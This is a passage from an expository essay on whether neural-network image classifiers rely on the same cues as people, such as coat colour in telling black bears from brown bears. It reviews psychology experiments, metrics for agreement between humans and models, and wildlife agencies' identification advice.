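Hohman and colleagues examined the network but only guessed what a person would do. Many other comparisons also don't measure the cue people use, because it seems obvious.

Researchers' guesses about colour can be badly wrong. In 1988 the psychologists Biederman and Ju had three judges decide which of 29 everyday objects had a telltale colour. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, later put the matter to 30 students, who had ten seconds to list three visible features of each object and afterwards named its typical colour. An object counted as strongly coloured if students often listed a colour first and at least 80% agreed on the typical one. Of the seven objects that the judges had picked, only the banana qualified. Fish, nails and forks came out among the least strongly coloured objects of all. (Tanaka and Presnell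 call this property "color diagnosticity". It concerns the colours people associate with an object, not whether colour separates two sets of photographs.)

The two tasks also gave different answers. Every student named brown as the typical colour of a table, but nobody listed it first as a feature. Tanaka and Presnell suggest that people list features that distinguish an object from the alternatives, and brown doesn't distinguish a table from a chair. Likewise, asking people what colour a brown bear is won't show how they tell it from a black bear.

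### What people list

For *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) recruited 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as the novices for the other's animals. Participants had two minutes to write down the characteristics of each animal. The table shows how many characteristics they listed for a typical bird species, such as the robin, beyond those they had listed for birds in general.

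| Features added per species | Bird experts | Dog experts |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and habitat | 5.06 | 3.15 |
| Colour or size of the bird | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Parts with a description | 1.25 | 0.58 |

Experts knew more than novices about what birds do and described their parts more precisely, but they listed hardly more colours and sizes. Later researchers have cited this study as evidence that birdwatchers are more likely than novices to list colour. The bird figures support this only weakly, unless many of the part descriptions mentioned colour. Many may have, since Tanaka and Taylor give "brown feathers" as an example of a described part, but they don't report a separate count for colour.

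A list can also include cues that a person doesn't need. In a second experiment, participants named black-and-white pictures as fast as they could. Bird experts gave the species, such as "robin" or "cardinal" rather than "bird", on 74% of trials, so they could often manage without colour. Dog experts named the breed on only 40% of trials. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this difference to the two hobbies, since birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, whereas dog experts mostly handle one or two breeds.

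In a third experiment, participants saw a name, then a picture, and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. Bird experts confirmed "robin" about as quickly as "bird", in 635 and 616 milliseconds. Dog experts looking at birds were slower to confirm "robin", at 824 milliseconds, than "bird", at 737. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014), in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise*, found the same pattern online with 23 birders. An expert therefore sees two similar species as separate categories almost from the first glance, and may not be able to say what separates them.

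### Timing answers to altered pictures

Measuring response times avoids relying on what people say. Tanaka and Presnell showed 30 students an object's name and then a picture of it in its usual colour, in grey or in a wrong colour, and timed how long they took to confirm the match. For objects strongly associated with a colour, students took 612 milliseconds when the picture was in the usual colour, 667 in grey and 718 in a wrong colour. For other objects, they took 630, 635 and 662 milliseconds, with no reliable difference between these times.

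Two features of the design make this more convincing. Colour might help with strongly coloured objects only because their shapes are uninformative, so Tanaka and Presnell chose comparison objects that had taken people about as long to recognise in grey. They also worried that someone who reads "banana" can wait for yellow and ignore the shape, so in a separate experiment students named pictures without seeing a word first. Colour still helped with strongly coloured objects, although it slightly slowed the naming of lettuces and taxis.

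Not every study agrees that the strength of the association matters. Wurm, Legge and colleagues (1993), in *Color improves object recognition in normal and low vision*, found that people named foods faster in colour, but the gain was unrelated to how strongly each food was tied to its colour. Tanaka and Presnell reply that most foods are strongly coloured, which leaves too little variation for a relationship to show. The combined evidence is on their side. Bramão, Reis and colleagues (2011), in *The role of color information on object recognition*, pooled 35 experiments with 1,535 participants and expressed the benefit of colour as

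$$d = \frac{M_{\text{colour}} - M_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

where the $M$s are average performance with and without colour and $s$ is the standard deviation. The benefit was 0.43 for strongly coloured objects and 0.18 for the others, where it was only marginally significant.

How much colour helps also depends on which categories people are choosing between. Tanaka, Weiskopf and Williams (2001), in a review, note that yellow helps a shopper tell lemons from limes but isn't needed to tell lemons from pineapples. They still think recognition depends mainly on shape, since a blue rabbit is recognisably a rabbit. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that greyscale hardly affected people sorting photographs into broad categories. Two species of bear are more like lemons and limes, so we should expect colour to matter more in telling them apart.

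### Birdwatchers and false colours

The human experiment closest to the bear comparison is in Hagen, Vuong and colleagues' *The role of color in expert object recognition* (2014), which tested 15 expert birdwatchers, nominated by their peers, and 15 novices of similar age and education. A matching test with bird pictures confirmed that the groups differed in skill.

The photographs showed eight common kinds of bird, such as robins, cardinals and woodpeckers. Hagen and colleagues altered them in a colour space called L\*a\*b\*, which describes each pixel by its lightness ($L$), its position between green and red ($a$) and its position between blue and yellow ($b$). Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives grey. For false colours, the researchers reversed or exchanged the two colour values:

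$$(L, a, b) \rightarrow (L, -a, b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (L, a, b) \rightarrow (L, b, a)$$

They chose the colour change that looked most wrong for each kind of bird, and used different changes for different kinds so that participants couldn't learn to work out the true colours from the false ones.

The method keeps lightness nearly constant, which is an advantage for birds. On bears it would have the same drawback as greyscale conversion and channel swaps, since black fur wouldn't change and brown fur would stay lighter than black fur.

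On each trial, participants read a name for two and a half seconds, then saw a picture and answered yes or no. The researchers told them in advance which birds would appear, warned them that the colours might be wrong, and asked them to ignore colour and use other information such as shape. In a second experiment, experts did the same task at species level with 18 sparrows, warblers and finches. A wrong name was always that of another species in the same family, such as "Wilson's warbler" before a picture of a Nashville warbler.

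| | Natural colour | False colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, family level | 91.7%, 1,060 ms | 88.0%, 1,092 ms | 86.2%, 1,051 ms |
| Experts, family level | 99.6%, 819 ms | 99.0%, 858 ms | 98.7%, 878 ms |
| Experts, species level | 95.2%, 1,351 ms | 93.4%, 1,466 ms | 93.2%, 1,481 ms |

Novices became less accurate without natural colour, but their response times didn't change reliably. Experts became significantly slower at both levels, but their small drops in accuracy could have been chance. At family level, they made so few mistakes that an effect on accuracy would have been hard to detect. If the study had recorded only accuracy, it would have seemed that novices rely on colour and experts don't.

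To put the groups on one scale, Hagen and colleagues divided each person's average time for correct answers by the proportion they got right. Lower scores are better. Going by the averages in the table, novices score about 1,156 in natural colour (1,060/0.917) and 1,219 in grey (1,051/0.862), so they did worse in grey even though they answered slightly faster. On this measure colour helped both groups, and the size of the benefit did not differ reliably between them.

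Hagen and colleagues ranked each person's answers by speed and split them into quarters. Natural colour helped experts in every quarter, but it made no reliable difference to novices in the two fastest. In the third quarter, novices scored 1,207 with natural colour, 1,320 with grey and 1,416 with false colour (lower is better), and in the slowest quarter they still did better with natural colour than with grey. At species level, experts again did better with natural colour even in their fastest quarter, scoring 744, compared with 803 for grey and 791 for false colour.

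People recognised birds less well in false colours than in true ones, so they must have been comparing the colours with what they remembered of the bird. If colour only made the bird's parts easier to separate, swapping its red and green patches would have made no difference.

Colour affected the experts' fastest answers even though they had been told to ignore it, and Hagen and colleagues conclude that experts use colour automatically. An expert asked afterwards might sincerely report having gone by shape, and a researcher who relied on that report would record the wrong cue. Because of the instruction, the experiment may also underestimate how much birdwatchers use colour when they are free to.

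At species level, the experts kept 0.98 of their colour accuracy when the images were grey (93.2/95.2), while the bird network that Singh and colleagues tested kept 0.40. Much of that gap could come from the task, because the network had to choose among 200 species and the experts only had to accept or reject one name. Hagen and colleagues did not test novices at species level, so it remains open how far an ordinary person relies on colour to tell two similar species apart, which is the human half of the bear claim.

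### Making people pay to see

*Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition* (Deng, Krause and Fei-Fei, 2013) describes an online game built to find out which part of a picture people use. Altering the whole picture doesn't show this. The player sees example photographs of two similar bird species and a third photograph of one of the two species, blurred and with its colour removed. Clicking on the blurred photograph reveals a small circle, called a bubble, in full detail and colour. The player then names the species or passes.

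The scoring discourages both guessing and careless clicking. In the paper's example, a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one costs 300. If the player has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$100p - 300(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. The reward also shrinks as the player uncovers more of the bird, typically reaching zero at about 30% of the box around it. Passing costs nothing. The best strategy is to uncover the most informative spot and little else.

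Deng and colleagues recruited 275 paid online workers, who played 90,659 rounds averaging 25 seconds each. The workers named the right species in 71% of rounds, got 14% wrong and skipped the rest. In more than 90% of the successful rounds, they had uncovered less than a tenth of the box around the bird.

The parts players uncovered to identify a bird depended on which other species it could be. When they had to tell a common tern from a herring gull, they often uncovered the black patch on the tern's head. They uncovered the patch less often when the alternative was an Arctic tern, which has one too. Common and Arctic terns differ in tail length and in whether the beak has a black tip. A description of the cue people use for a common tern is therefore incomplete unless it names the other bird.

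Deng and colleagues then turned each bubble into a small detector that searched other photographs for a patch with similar edge directions and a similar mix of eleven basic colours, in roughly the same position. They fed the responses of all the detectors to a simple classifier. On 200 species it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 26.5% when the bubbles came from random places. On a subset of 14 woodpeckers and vireos, it scored 58.5% for ranking photographs of the right species first, compared with 43.7% with random bubbles, so people had evidently picked informative places. These accuracies are low by later standards, and a modern network learns to find useful patches without such help.

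The game has two weaknesses as a test for colour. A click uncovers colour and texture together, so a player who uncovers a patch of a bear's flank might be looking for either. Players can also see the blurred outline without clicking, so the record of clicks doesn't show whether they used overall shape.

### Recording where people look

Eye tracking requires no deliberate choice from the participant. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (Rong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports gaze data for every photograph in CUB, the bird collection used for many of the classifiers described earlier. The 25 participants had no special knowledge of birds. Each participant compared example photographs of two similar species for as long as they liked, saw a new photograph of one of them for three seconds, and then chose the species. Five participants viewed each photograph.

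The researchers turned the gaze on each photograph into a map:

$$H(x) = \sum_k t_k \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x_k$ is a point where someone's gaze rested and $t_k$ is how long it stayed there. The spread $\sigma$ is 75 pixels on the screen, roughly the width of the area a person sees sharply at once. The result looks much like a heat map from a network.

To check whether people looked in useful places, Rong and colleagues divided the bird into seven parts and used CUB's labels to find which part differed most between the two species. In 84.4% of photographs, people had looked longest at that part. This figure has no baseline, and a viewer who looked mostly at the same part of every bird might also score well. The method also adds up the differences for each part without adjusting for how many labels the part has.

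They also trained new networks on photographs with everything blacked out except the most important 5% of pixels. Accuracy was 81% when people's gaze determined which pixels to keep, and around 70% when a trained network's heat maps did. This suggests that people had found more informative spots. But the test photographs were masked in the same way, and people who have just compared two particular species tend to look at the same part of every photograph of them. The position of the visible pixels could therefore have helped the networks identify the species.

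Using gaze data only in training is a fairer test of what it adds. Rong and colleagues cut nine crops from the areas people looked at most in each training photograph and added them to the training set. Accuracy on complete, unmarked photographs rose from 85.58% to 88.00%. When they took the crops from a network's own heat maps instead, accuracy reached 87.68% with one type of map and 87.73% with another. The better type therefore gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement without human data, and the remaining difference was about 16 of the 5,794 test photographs.

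A second method fed the gaze map into the network along with the photograph. It reached 86.99% with the gaze map, against 85.66% with the better of two kinds of heat map. Gaze clearly helped more than the heat maps here, but the method needs someone to look at every new photograph first.

Gaze maps, like heat maps, show which part of a picture was used but not which feature of that part mattered. In one of the paper's examples, people looked mainly at white feathers on a black wing, while the network's heat map highlighted the bird's yellow head. The maps show that the places differ, but not whether people used the whiteness of the feathers or the pattern they formed. The problem is worse for bears, because the coat fills much of the picture and a viewer can take in its colour without looking straight at any part of it. Someone might decide entirely by colour while looking at the bear's face,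 which is where people tend to look on an animal.

### Which people?

The clicks and the gaze data both came from beginners who had just studied example photographs. These data show what people notice when comparing two pictures, which may differ from the cues a hiker uses in the woods or an expert has learned over many years.

The term "expert" needs a definition. Shen and colleagues recommend objective tests, because people's ratings of their own expertise don't always predict how well they perform. They also describe expertise as a continuum, and their test for birders ranges from blue jays to pairs that fairly expert birders find difficult, such as hairy and downy woodpeckers. The quarter-by-quarter results of Hagen and colleagues suggest that a result from one point on that scale may not hold at another.

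Field guides and teaching materials describe how people ought to decide, which is a third version of human reasoning. A video lesson from All About Birds, a Cornell Lab of Ornithology website, teaches that a bird's colour pattern is more useful than colour itself. A lazuli bunting and a bluebird are both blue above with some orange on the breast, but the bunting has bold white bars on its wings. The presenters recommend looking at the head and wings, and combining colour pattern with size and shape, behaviour and habitat. They also warn that field guide pictures show perfect plumage, which birdwatchers rarely see.

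A classifier that separates two species by overall colour may match a beginner, partly match an expert who also uses shape, and contradict the field guide. For bears, the equivalent of the field guide is official advice, which is not to rely on colour. The claim that "the network decides as a human would" is therefore neither true nor false until the researcher specifies which humans, how much they know and which animals they are telling apart.

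An experiment on the bear claim would naturally use people with no special training and show them bears with normal and altered coats. However, both bears have a colour word in their names, and a participant who has just read "black bear" knows what colour to look for. Tanaka and Taylor excluded every species with such a name from their timing experiment. Experts could use the Latin names, but novices would have to learn new names from example photographs. If every black bear in those photographs were black, the experimenter would be teaching novices the cue that the experiment was meant to detect.

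## Scoring the agreement between model and people

The choice of score for how well a network and people agree depends on whether researchers measured the important parts of each photograph, the accuracy lost without a cue, or the answers to individual photographs.

### Overlap between importance maps

A network's heat map and a map of people's clicks or gaze cover the same photograph, so it is easy to lay one over the other. A common score keeps only the values above a threshold in each map, which leaves two regions. It then divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

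$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the people's region, $H$, and the network's region, $S$, divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose we divide a photograph of a bear into a 10 by 10 grid. People marked a block of 16 squares over the head. The network's map also marks 16 squares, 8 of them inside the block. The two regions share 8 squares and together cover 24, so the IoU is 8/24, or about 0.33.

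The pointing game is a looser score that depends only on whether the network's most important pixel lies in the region people marked. If people marked the whole head and the network uses only the nose, the network gets full marks in the pointing game but a low IoU.

Rank correlation avoids the threshold. It ranks the $n$ parts of the picture by importance in each map and compares the ranks, where $d$ is the difference between a part's two ranks:

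$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose people rank five parts in the order face, ears, flank, legs, grass, and the network's order is flank, face, grass, ears, legs. The squared differences in rank add up to 14, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

Whether 0.3 is low depends on how well people agree with each other. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) repeatedly split their participants into two halves and correlated the halves' maps. The average correlation was 0.66. They treat this as the ceiling and divide each network's correlation by it, which would turn 0.3 into 45%. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues for judging models of the brain against the same kind of ceiling, the consistency between subjects.

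A score also needs a baseline, and random maps set it too low. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so people's maps cluster there. Suppose the people's block, on the bear's head, is one column to the right of centre. A map that always marks the central 16 squares shares 12 squares with that block, and the two together cover 20, for an IoU of 0.60. That is nearly twice the network's score, even though the map is the same for every photograph. Sixteen squares scattered at random would average about 0.09, which makes the network look good by comparison. Fel and colleagues used a fixed map as a control, the average of all their human maps. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested agreed with people better than this map did.

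### Profiles of lost accuracy

Experiments that suppress one cue at a time give each party a profile, a list of relative accuracies. A simple way to compare two profiles is the average gap across the $K$ cues:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|R_k^{\text{people}} - R_k^{\text{model}}\right|$$

In Burgert and colleagues' results for greyscale, smoothed texture and the 3-by-3 shuffle, CLIP's gaps from people are 0.015, 0.030 and 0.006, which average 0.017. The standard ResNet50's gaps average 0.131.

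CLIP's small average gap is only weak evidence that it relies on the same cues as people, because these three alterations barely affect people. An imaginary classifier that loses nothing under any alteration would have an average gap of 0.019, almost as small as CLIP's. The average gap also depends on which alterations we include. EfficientNet's is 0.065 on these three and 0.18 once we add the 6-by-6 shuffle.

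The main advantage of profiles over maps is that colour can have its own entry. However, correlating the profiles would hide differences in how much people and the model rely on the cues. If people keep 98%, 96% and 94% of their accuracy and the model keeps 80%, 60% and 40%, the two profiles correlate perfectly, although the model relies far more on every cue.

### Error consistency

If two parties decide in the same way, they should find the same photographs difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

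$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of photographs that both parties get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two independent parties with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would reach by chance. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 of 100 bears correctly, with these results:

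| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 85 | 5 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 5 |

The network and the person are each right on 90% of the photographs, and they agree on 90%. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of the person's answers that a network would have to copy to get the same score, if it answered independently the rest of the time. Here that share is 44%.

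The person and the network can reach a kappa of 0.44 without sharing a cue. Suppose 20 of the 100 photographs are too dark to be useful. The person goes by the shape of the face and the network by the colour of the coat. Both get the 80 clear photographs right and guess on the rest. On average, this produces the table above and the same kappa. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

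A low kappa is more informative than a high one, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found mostly low values when they reanalysed experiments in which people and ImageNet-trained networks sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with the ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that networks and people very probably use different strategies.

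Part of that gap comes from the measure. When accuracies differ, the parties can't agree on everything. In the silhouette experiment people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so agreement could not exceed 79% and kappa could not exceed 0.56. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, give the general limit for accuracies that differ by $d$:

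$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

They also found that shared bias raises kappa. The original analysis scored "dog" by averaging a network's probabilities over all the dog breeds. This averaging biased the networks heavily towards the same categories, so they made many of the same mistakes. The very high agreement between networks disappeared when a newly trained classifier replaced the averaging.

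Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 photographs the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2. When they reanalysed a later comparison of 52 networks with people, the gap between networks and people remained, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. Easy photographs are useless because kappa is zero if only the model or only the person makes errors, and undefined if neither does. A test on bears would therefore need plenty of difficult or unusual animals.

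*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) raises another objection, that kappa ignores which wrong answer the person or the network gave. This does not matter with only two bears to choose from, because there is only one possible wrong answer. But with a thousand classes, if a person calls a black bear a brown bear and a network calls it a Newfoundland dog, kappa counts them as agreeing.

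### Explanation alignment

Researchers have mostly used map overlap to examine single photographs or compare explanation methods. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024) average the overlap over a whole dataset and report the result beside accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons. Their "human explanations" are regions that the researchers consider relevant, such as the mouth in a photograph of a face or the box around an object, and don't come from experiments on people.

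In the first test, two networks were trained to classify handwritten digits in pictures with a coloured square in the corner. The square's colour indicated the digit in the first network's training pictures and was random in the second's. On new pictures with informative colours, the networks had similar accuracy, 99.6% and 98.1%, but very different pointing-game scores. The most important pixel lay on the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the first network and 69.9% for the second. When the colours were random, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

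The second test used photographs of smiling and unsmiling people. One network was trained on photographs in which nearly all the black-haired people smiled and almost none of the blond people did. It reached 93.6% accuracy on test photographs with a similar imbalance, but its most important pixel was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced photographs, the most important pixel was on the mouth in 26.3% of photographs. That share is still low, partly because a smile also shows in the cheeks and eyes.

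In both tests, scoring exposed a network that relied on colour, but only because the colour was in the wrong place. A bear's coat lies inside any box around the bear, so a network that used only coat colour could score very well. Bang and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a network that identifies apples only by their redness.

They also scored 195 ImageNet networks, using the boxes around objects as the human regions. IoU and the pointing game ranked the networks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.902. The choice of heat-map method mattered far more than the choice of score. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with maps based on simple gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. An overlap score therefore means little unless the researcher names the heat-map method, and two networks can be compared only if the method suits both.

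### ClickMe and harmonisation

In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) collected maps on a much larger scale through an online game called ClickMe. The player sees a photograph with its category name and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising the object. A network is given only the painted parts and classifies the object. The sooner its answer is correct, the more points the player earns, but the player gets none if this takes more than seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

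To check the maps, the researchers flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. People reached their best performance once the most important 40% of the painted area was visible, which was 6% of the picture. When the visible parts were chosen using maps of where people look without a task, they needed the whole picture to perform as well.

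ClickMe players nearly always painted the face when the image showed an animal, but this doesn't mean that people tell bears apart by their faces. The game doesn't name an alternative category, and Deng and colleagues showed with their bird game that the parts people choose depend on what else the animal could be. A ClickMe map of a brown bear shows what makes it recognisable as a bear, which may have little to do with what distinguishes it from other kinds of bear.

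Linsley and colleagues then used the maps in training. They gave a ResNet-50 an attention module, which strengthens the network's responses in some places and weakens them in others, and penalised the module for departing from the human maps. The error rate fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. Both figures are high because the networks trained on a fraction of ImageNet. Agreement with people's maps rose from 64% to 89% of the level people reach with each other. Simple boxes around the objects helped less, so the detail in the maps was useful.

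Fel and colleagues extended this to existing networks without a special module. They used the gradient of a network's output with respect to each pixel as its importance map, and correlated it with the ClickMe map for the same photograph. DenseNet121 came closest to people, at 38% of the ceiling. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly and reached 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which classified 63% correctly.

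Their remedy, harmonisation, adds a term to the training loss. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the network's importance map and $\phi$ is the human one. $P_i$ shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so that the comparison covers both fine detail and broad layout. $z$ puts the maps on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only the parts of above-average importance. After harmonisation, the agreement with people of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%.

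Since the training rewards agreement between maps, the higher map score is unsurprising. A separate experiment is better evidence because it shows that harmonisation also changed how the network answered. Fel and colleagues had 199 people decide quickly whether pictures showed an animal, with anywhere from 1% to 100% of the important pixels visible, and plotted how accuracy rose as more became visible. The harmonised transformer's curve was closer to the human one than the ordinary transformer's, although its training had not rewarded this.

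### Does closer agreement mean better performance?

In these training experiments, agreement and accuracy rose together, but this has not always held for networks that were not trained to agree with people. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with ClickMe maps and with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. For years, more accurate networks were also more like people and monkeys, but past a certain accuracy the trend reversed.

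The method could explain part of the reversal in the maps. Many recent networks are transformers, and Bang and colleagues found that gradient maps of transformers tend to highlight square patches, which lowers their overlap with human regions. But the method can't explain all of the reversal, because ConvNext is not a transformer, and Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off in their animal experiment, which compares answers and doesn't need a gradient map.

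Qian and colleagues found a decline with another measure. For two categories, they find the direction in a network's activity that best separates them and record each picture's position along it. They do the same with activity from a monkey's visual cortex, then correlate the two sets of positions within each category. A high correlation means that pictures that are clear cases for the network also tend to be clear cases for the monkey. (For the bears, the margin between the two logits could serve as the network's position, and the share of people who answer "black bear" as the human one.) The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Networks trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24. The study used only two monkeys, and its results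 may not hold for people.

Error consistency shows no clear trend with network accuracy. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues reanalysed, the errors of more accurate networks were more human-like on silhouettes but less human-like on ordinary photographs. Accuracy made no difference on line drawings or on pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

The reversal may have happened because the best networks found useful cues that people don't use. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that some of the recent gains come from shortcuts in ImageNet. If so, the more human-like network might do better on photographs from outside ImageNet, which a test of this would have to use.

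The evidence on robustness is mixed. In the study by Linsley and colleagues, the network whose maps agreed best with people's had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. But Qian and colleagues found that nine adversarially trained networks, with a score of 0.27, were no more like monkeys than ordinary networks were.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer to agree more closely with people and looked for side effects. He adjusted only its attention weights, to match maps of where people look in photographs. Agreement improved on all five measures, and by more than in a control network trained on the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on corrupted copies of its images and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual settings. Knights's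 claim that agreement rose without harming performance is fair, but accuracy and robustness did not improve either. His maps came from people with no recognition task, the kind that proved less useful than ClickMe maps for recognising animals, so perhaps a classifier had little to gain from them. The same procedure lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7% and also reduced its agreement with people.

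Bang and colleagues expected networks that agreed more with people to transfer better to new tasks, but they found no correlation. They gave a simple classifier one example from each of 100 new categories, using an ImageNet network's activity to represent each image, and tested it on other examples. The new pictures were tiny and usually showed a single object, so relying on the background might not have hurt a network's performance.

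These results suggest that human maps can improve a network when they contain information about the task that the labels lack. The results don't support treating a high agreement score as a sign that a network is accurate or robust.

### Same patch, different property

Heat maps and gaze maps don't show which property of a patch mattered, so a person who goes by the shape of a bear's muzzle and a network that goes by its colour could get a perfect overlap score. The animal experiment by Fel and colleagues measures how much of the important area people and the network each need, but it doesn't separate colour from shape either. Comparing how much accuracy each loses under different alterations of the image can separate them, if one of the alterations changes the colour.

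Even when their profiles match, a model and people can both depend on colour but sort colours differently. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) tested this with plain blocks of colour in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*. They showed 100 people two pairs of colours at a time and asked which pair's colours were more alike. For the networks, they compared the activity that each colour produced near the output. The table shows how often each method picked the same pair as most people across 200 comparisons. Guessing would match most people's choice 50% of the time.

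| Method | Matched the majority |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 46.5% |
| ResNet, trained to classify photographs | 56.5% |
| Network trained to copy artistic styles | 66.0% |
| Wavelet model | 71.0% |
| Distance in a colour space based on human vision | 73.0% |

Neither of the two classifiers did reliably better than guessing. The ResNet, for example, treated light brown and purple as more alike than light green and light yellow, whereas people consistently chose the green and yellow as the more similar pair. The wavelet model, a much simpler program that breaks an image into patterns of different sizes, matched people's choices almost as well as the colour space designed to match human vision.

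Nadler and colleagues picked 140 of their 200 colour pairs because the ResNet and the wavelet model gave very different results for them, which made the test harder for the ResNet than a random choice of colours would have. In comparisons that included at least one of the other 60 pairs, the ResNet matched the majority 71.1% of the time. Blocks of pure colour are also unlike anything it had trained on, and a network that groups colours oddly may still easily separate black fur from brown. The result shows that the ResNet's measure of colour similarity can differ from people's judgements, which matters most for intermediate shades. All the methods, including the wavelet model, matched people least well when a pair contained a very light or very dark colour, which is relevant here because a black bear's coat is very dark.

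An experimenter could compare how people and the network use colour by recolouring one bear in ten steps, from black to pale brown, and noting where each changes its answer. Suppose people switch to "brown bear" at the fourth step and the network at the seventh. A test that used only the two extremes would find that they rely on colour equally, because both change their answer, and would miss their disagreement from the fourth step to the sixth.

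## When people and the model share a mistaken cue

Suppose further tests confirm that InceptionV1 and untrained people both rely on coat colour to tell black bears from brown bears. The network and the people would then agree closely because they share a cue. But wildlife agencies in places where both species live advise against using coat colour to tell them apart.

### What wildlife agencies advise

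The National Park Service's *Bear Identification* calls the name "black bear" misleading because the animals range from black through grey and cinnamon to white. It tells visitors "do not depend on the bear's coloration". Brown bears, which North Americans usually call grizzlies when they live inland, range from pale blond to almost black. Idaho Fish and Game's *Overview* of bear identification tells people not to use colour or size to identify the species. The Montana Fish, Wildlife & Parks *Bear Identification Course* for hunters calls coat colour "the least reliable characteristic".

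The agencies recommend these features instead:

| Feature | Black bear | Brown bear |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulders | No hump | Prominent hump of muscle |
| Face in profile | Straight | Dished between the eyes and the nose |
| Ears | Taller and more prominent | Short and round |
| Front claws | Under 5 cm, sharply curved, dark | 5 to 10 cm, gently curved, often light |

Idaho Fish and Game warns against relying on any one of these alone. Mike Madel, a Montana bear biologist, tells hunters to look for the hump first, since a dished face can be hard to see on a moving bear. The Park Service lists size as a difference but advises against relying on colour and size alone, while the Montana course rejects size because an adult black bear can weigh as much as a female grizzly. Claw colour is the only colour in the table, and grass or snow will often hide the claws in a photograph.

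In Montana, hunters may shoot black bears in season, but federal and state law protect grizzlies. Killing a grizzly can bring penalties of up to $50,000 and a year in jail. The course asks hunters to imagine telling a young, dark grizzly from an adult, cinnamon-coloured black bear in poor light. Someone who went by colour would take the grizzly for a black bear and the black bear for a grizzly.

### Why the coats overlap

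Puckett, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic architecture and evolution of color variation in American black bears*, measured the light reflected by hair samples from 391 black bears and 33 brown bears, on a scale from 0 to 255. The median was 5 for black bears with black coats, 67 for black bears with cinnamon or other brown coats, and 48 for brown bears. A typical black bear with a brown coat was therefore a little lighter than a typical brown bear.

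To find the cause, the researchers compared the genomes of 151 black bears with the reflectance of their hair. One region stood out, containing TYRP1, a gene that helps cells make dark pigment. In lighter bears, a change of one letter in the gene replaces the amino acid arginine with cysteine at position 153 of the protein. In a larger group of 317 bears, the median reflectance was 4.7 with no copies of this variant, 50.3 with one and 94.0 with two. One copy is therefore enough to make a black bear about as light as a typical brown bear.

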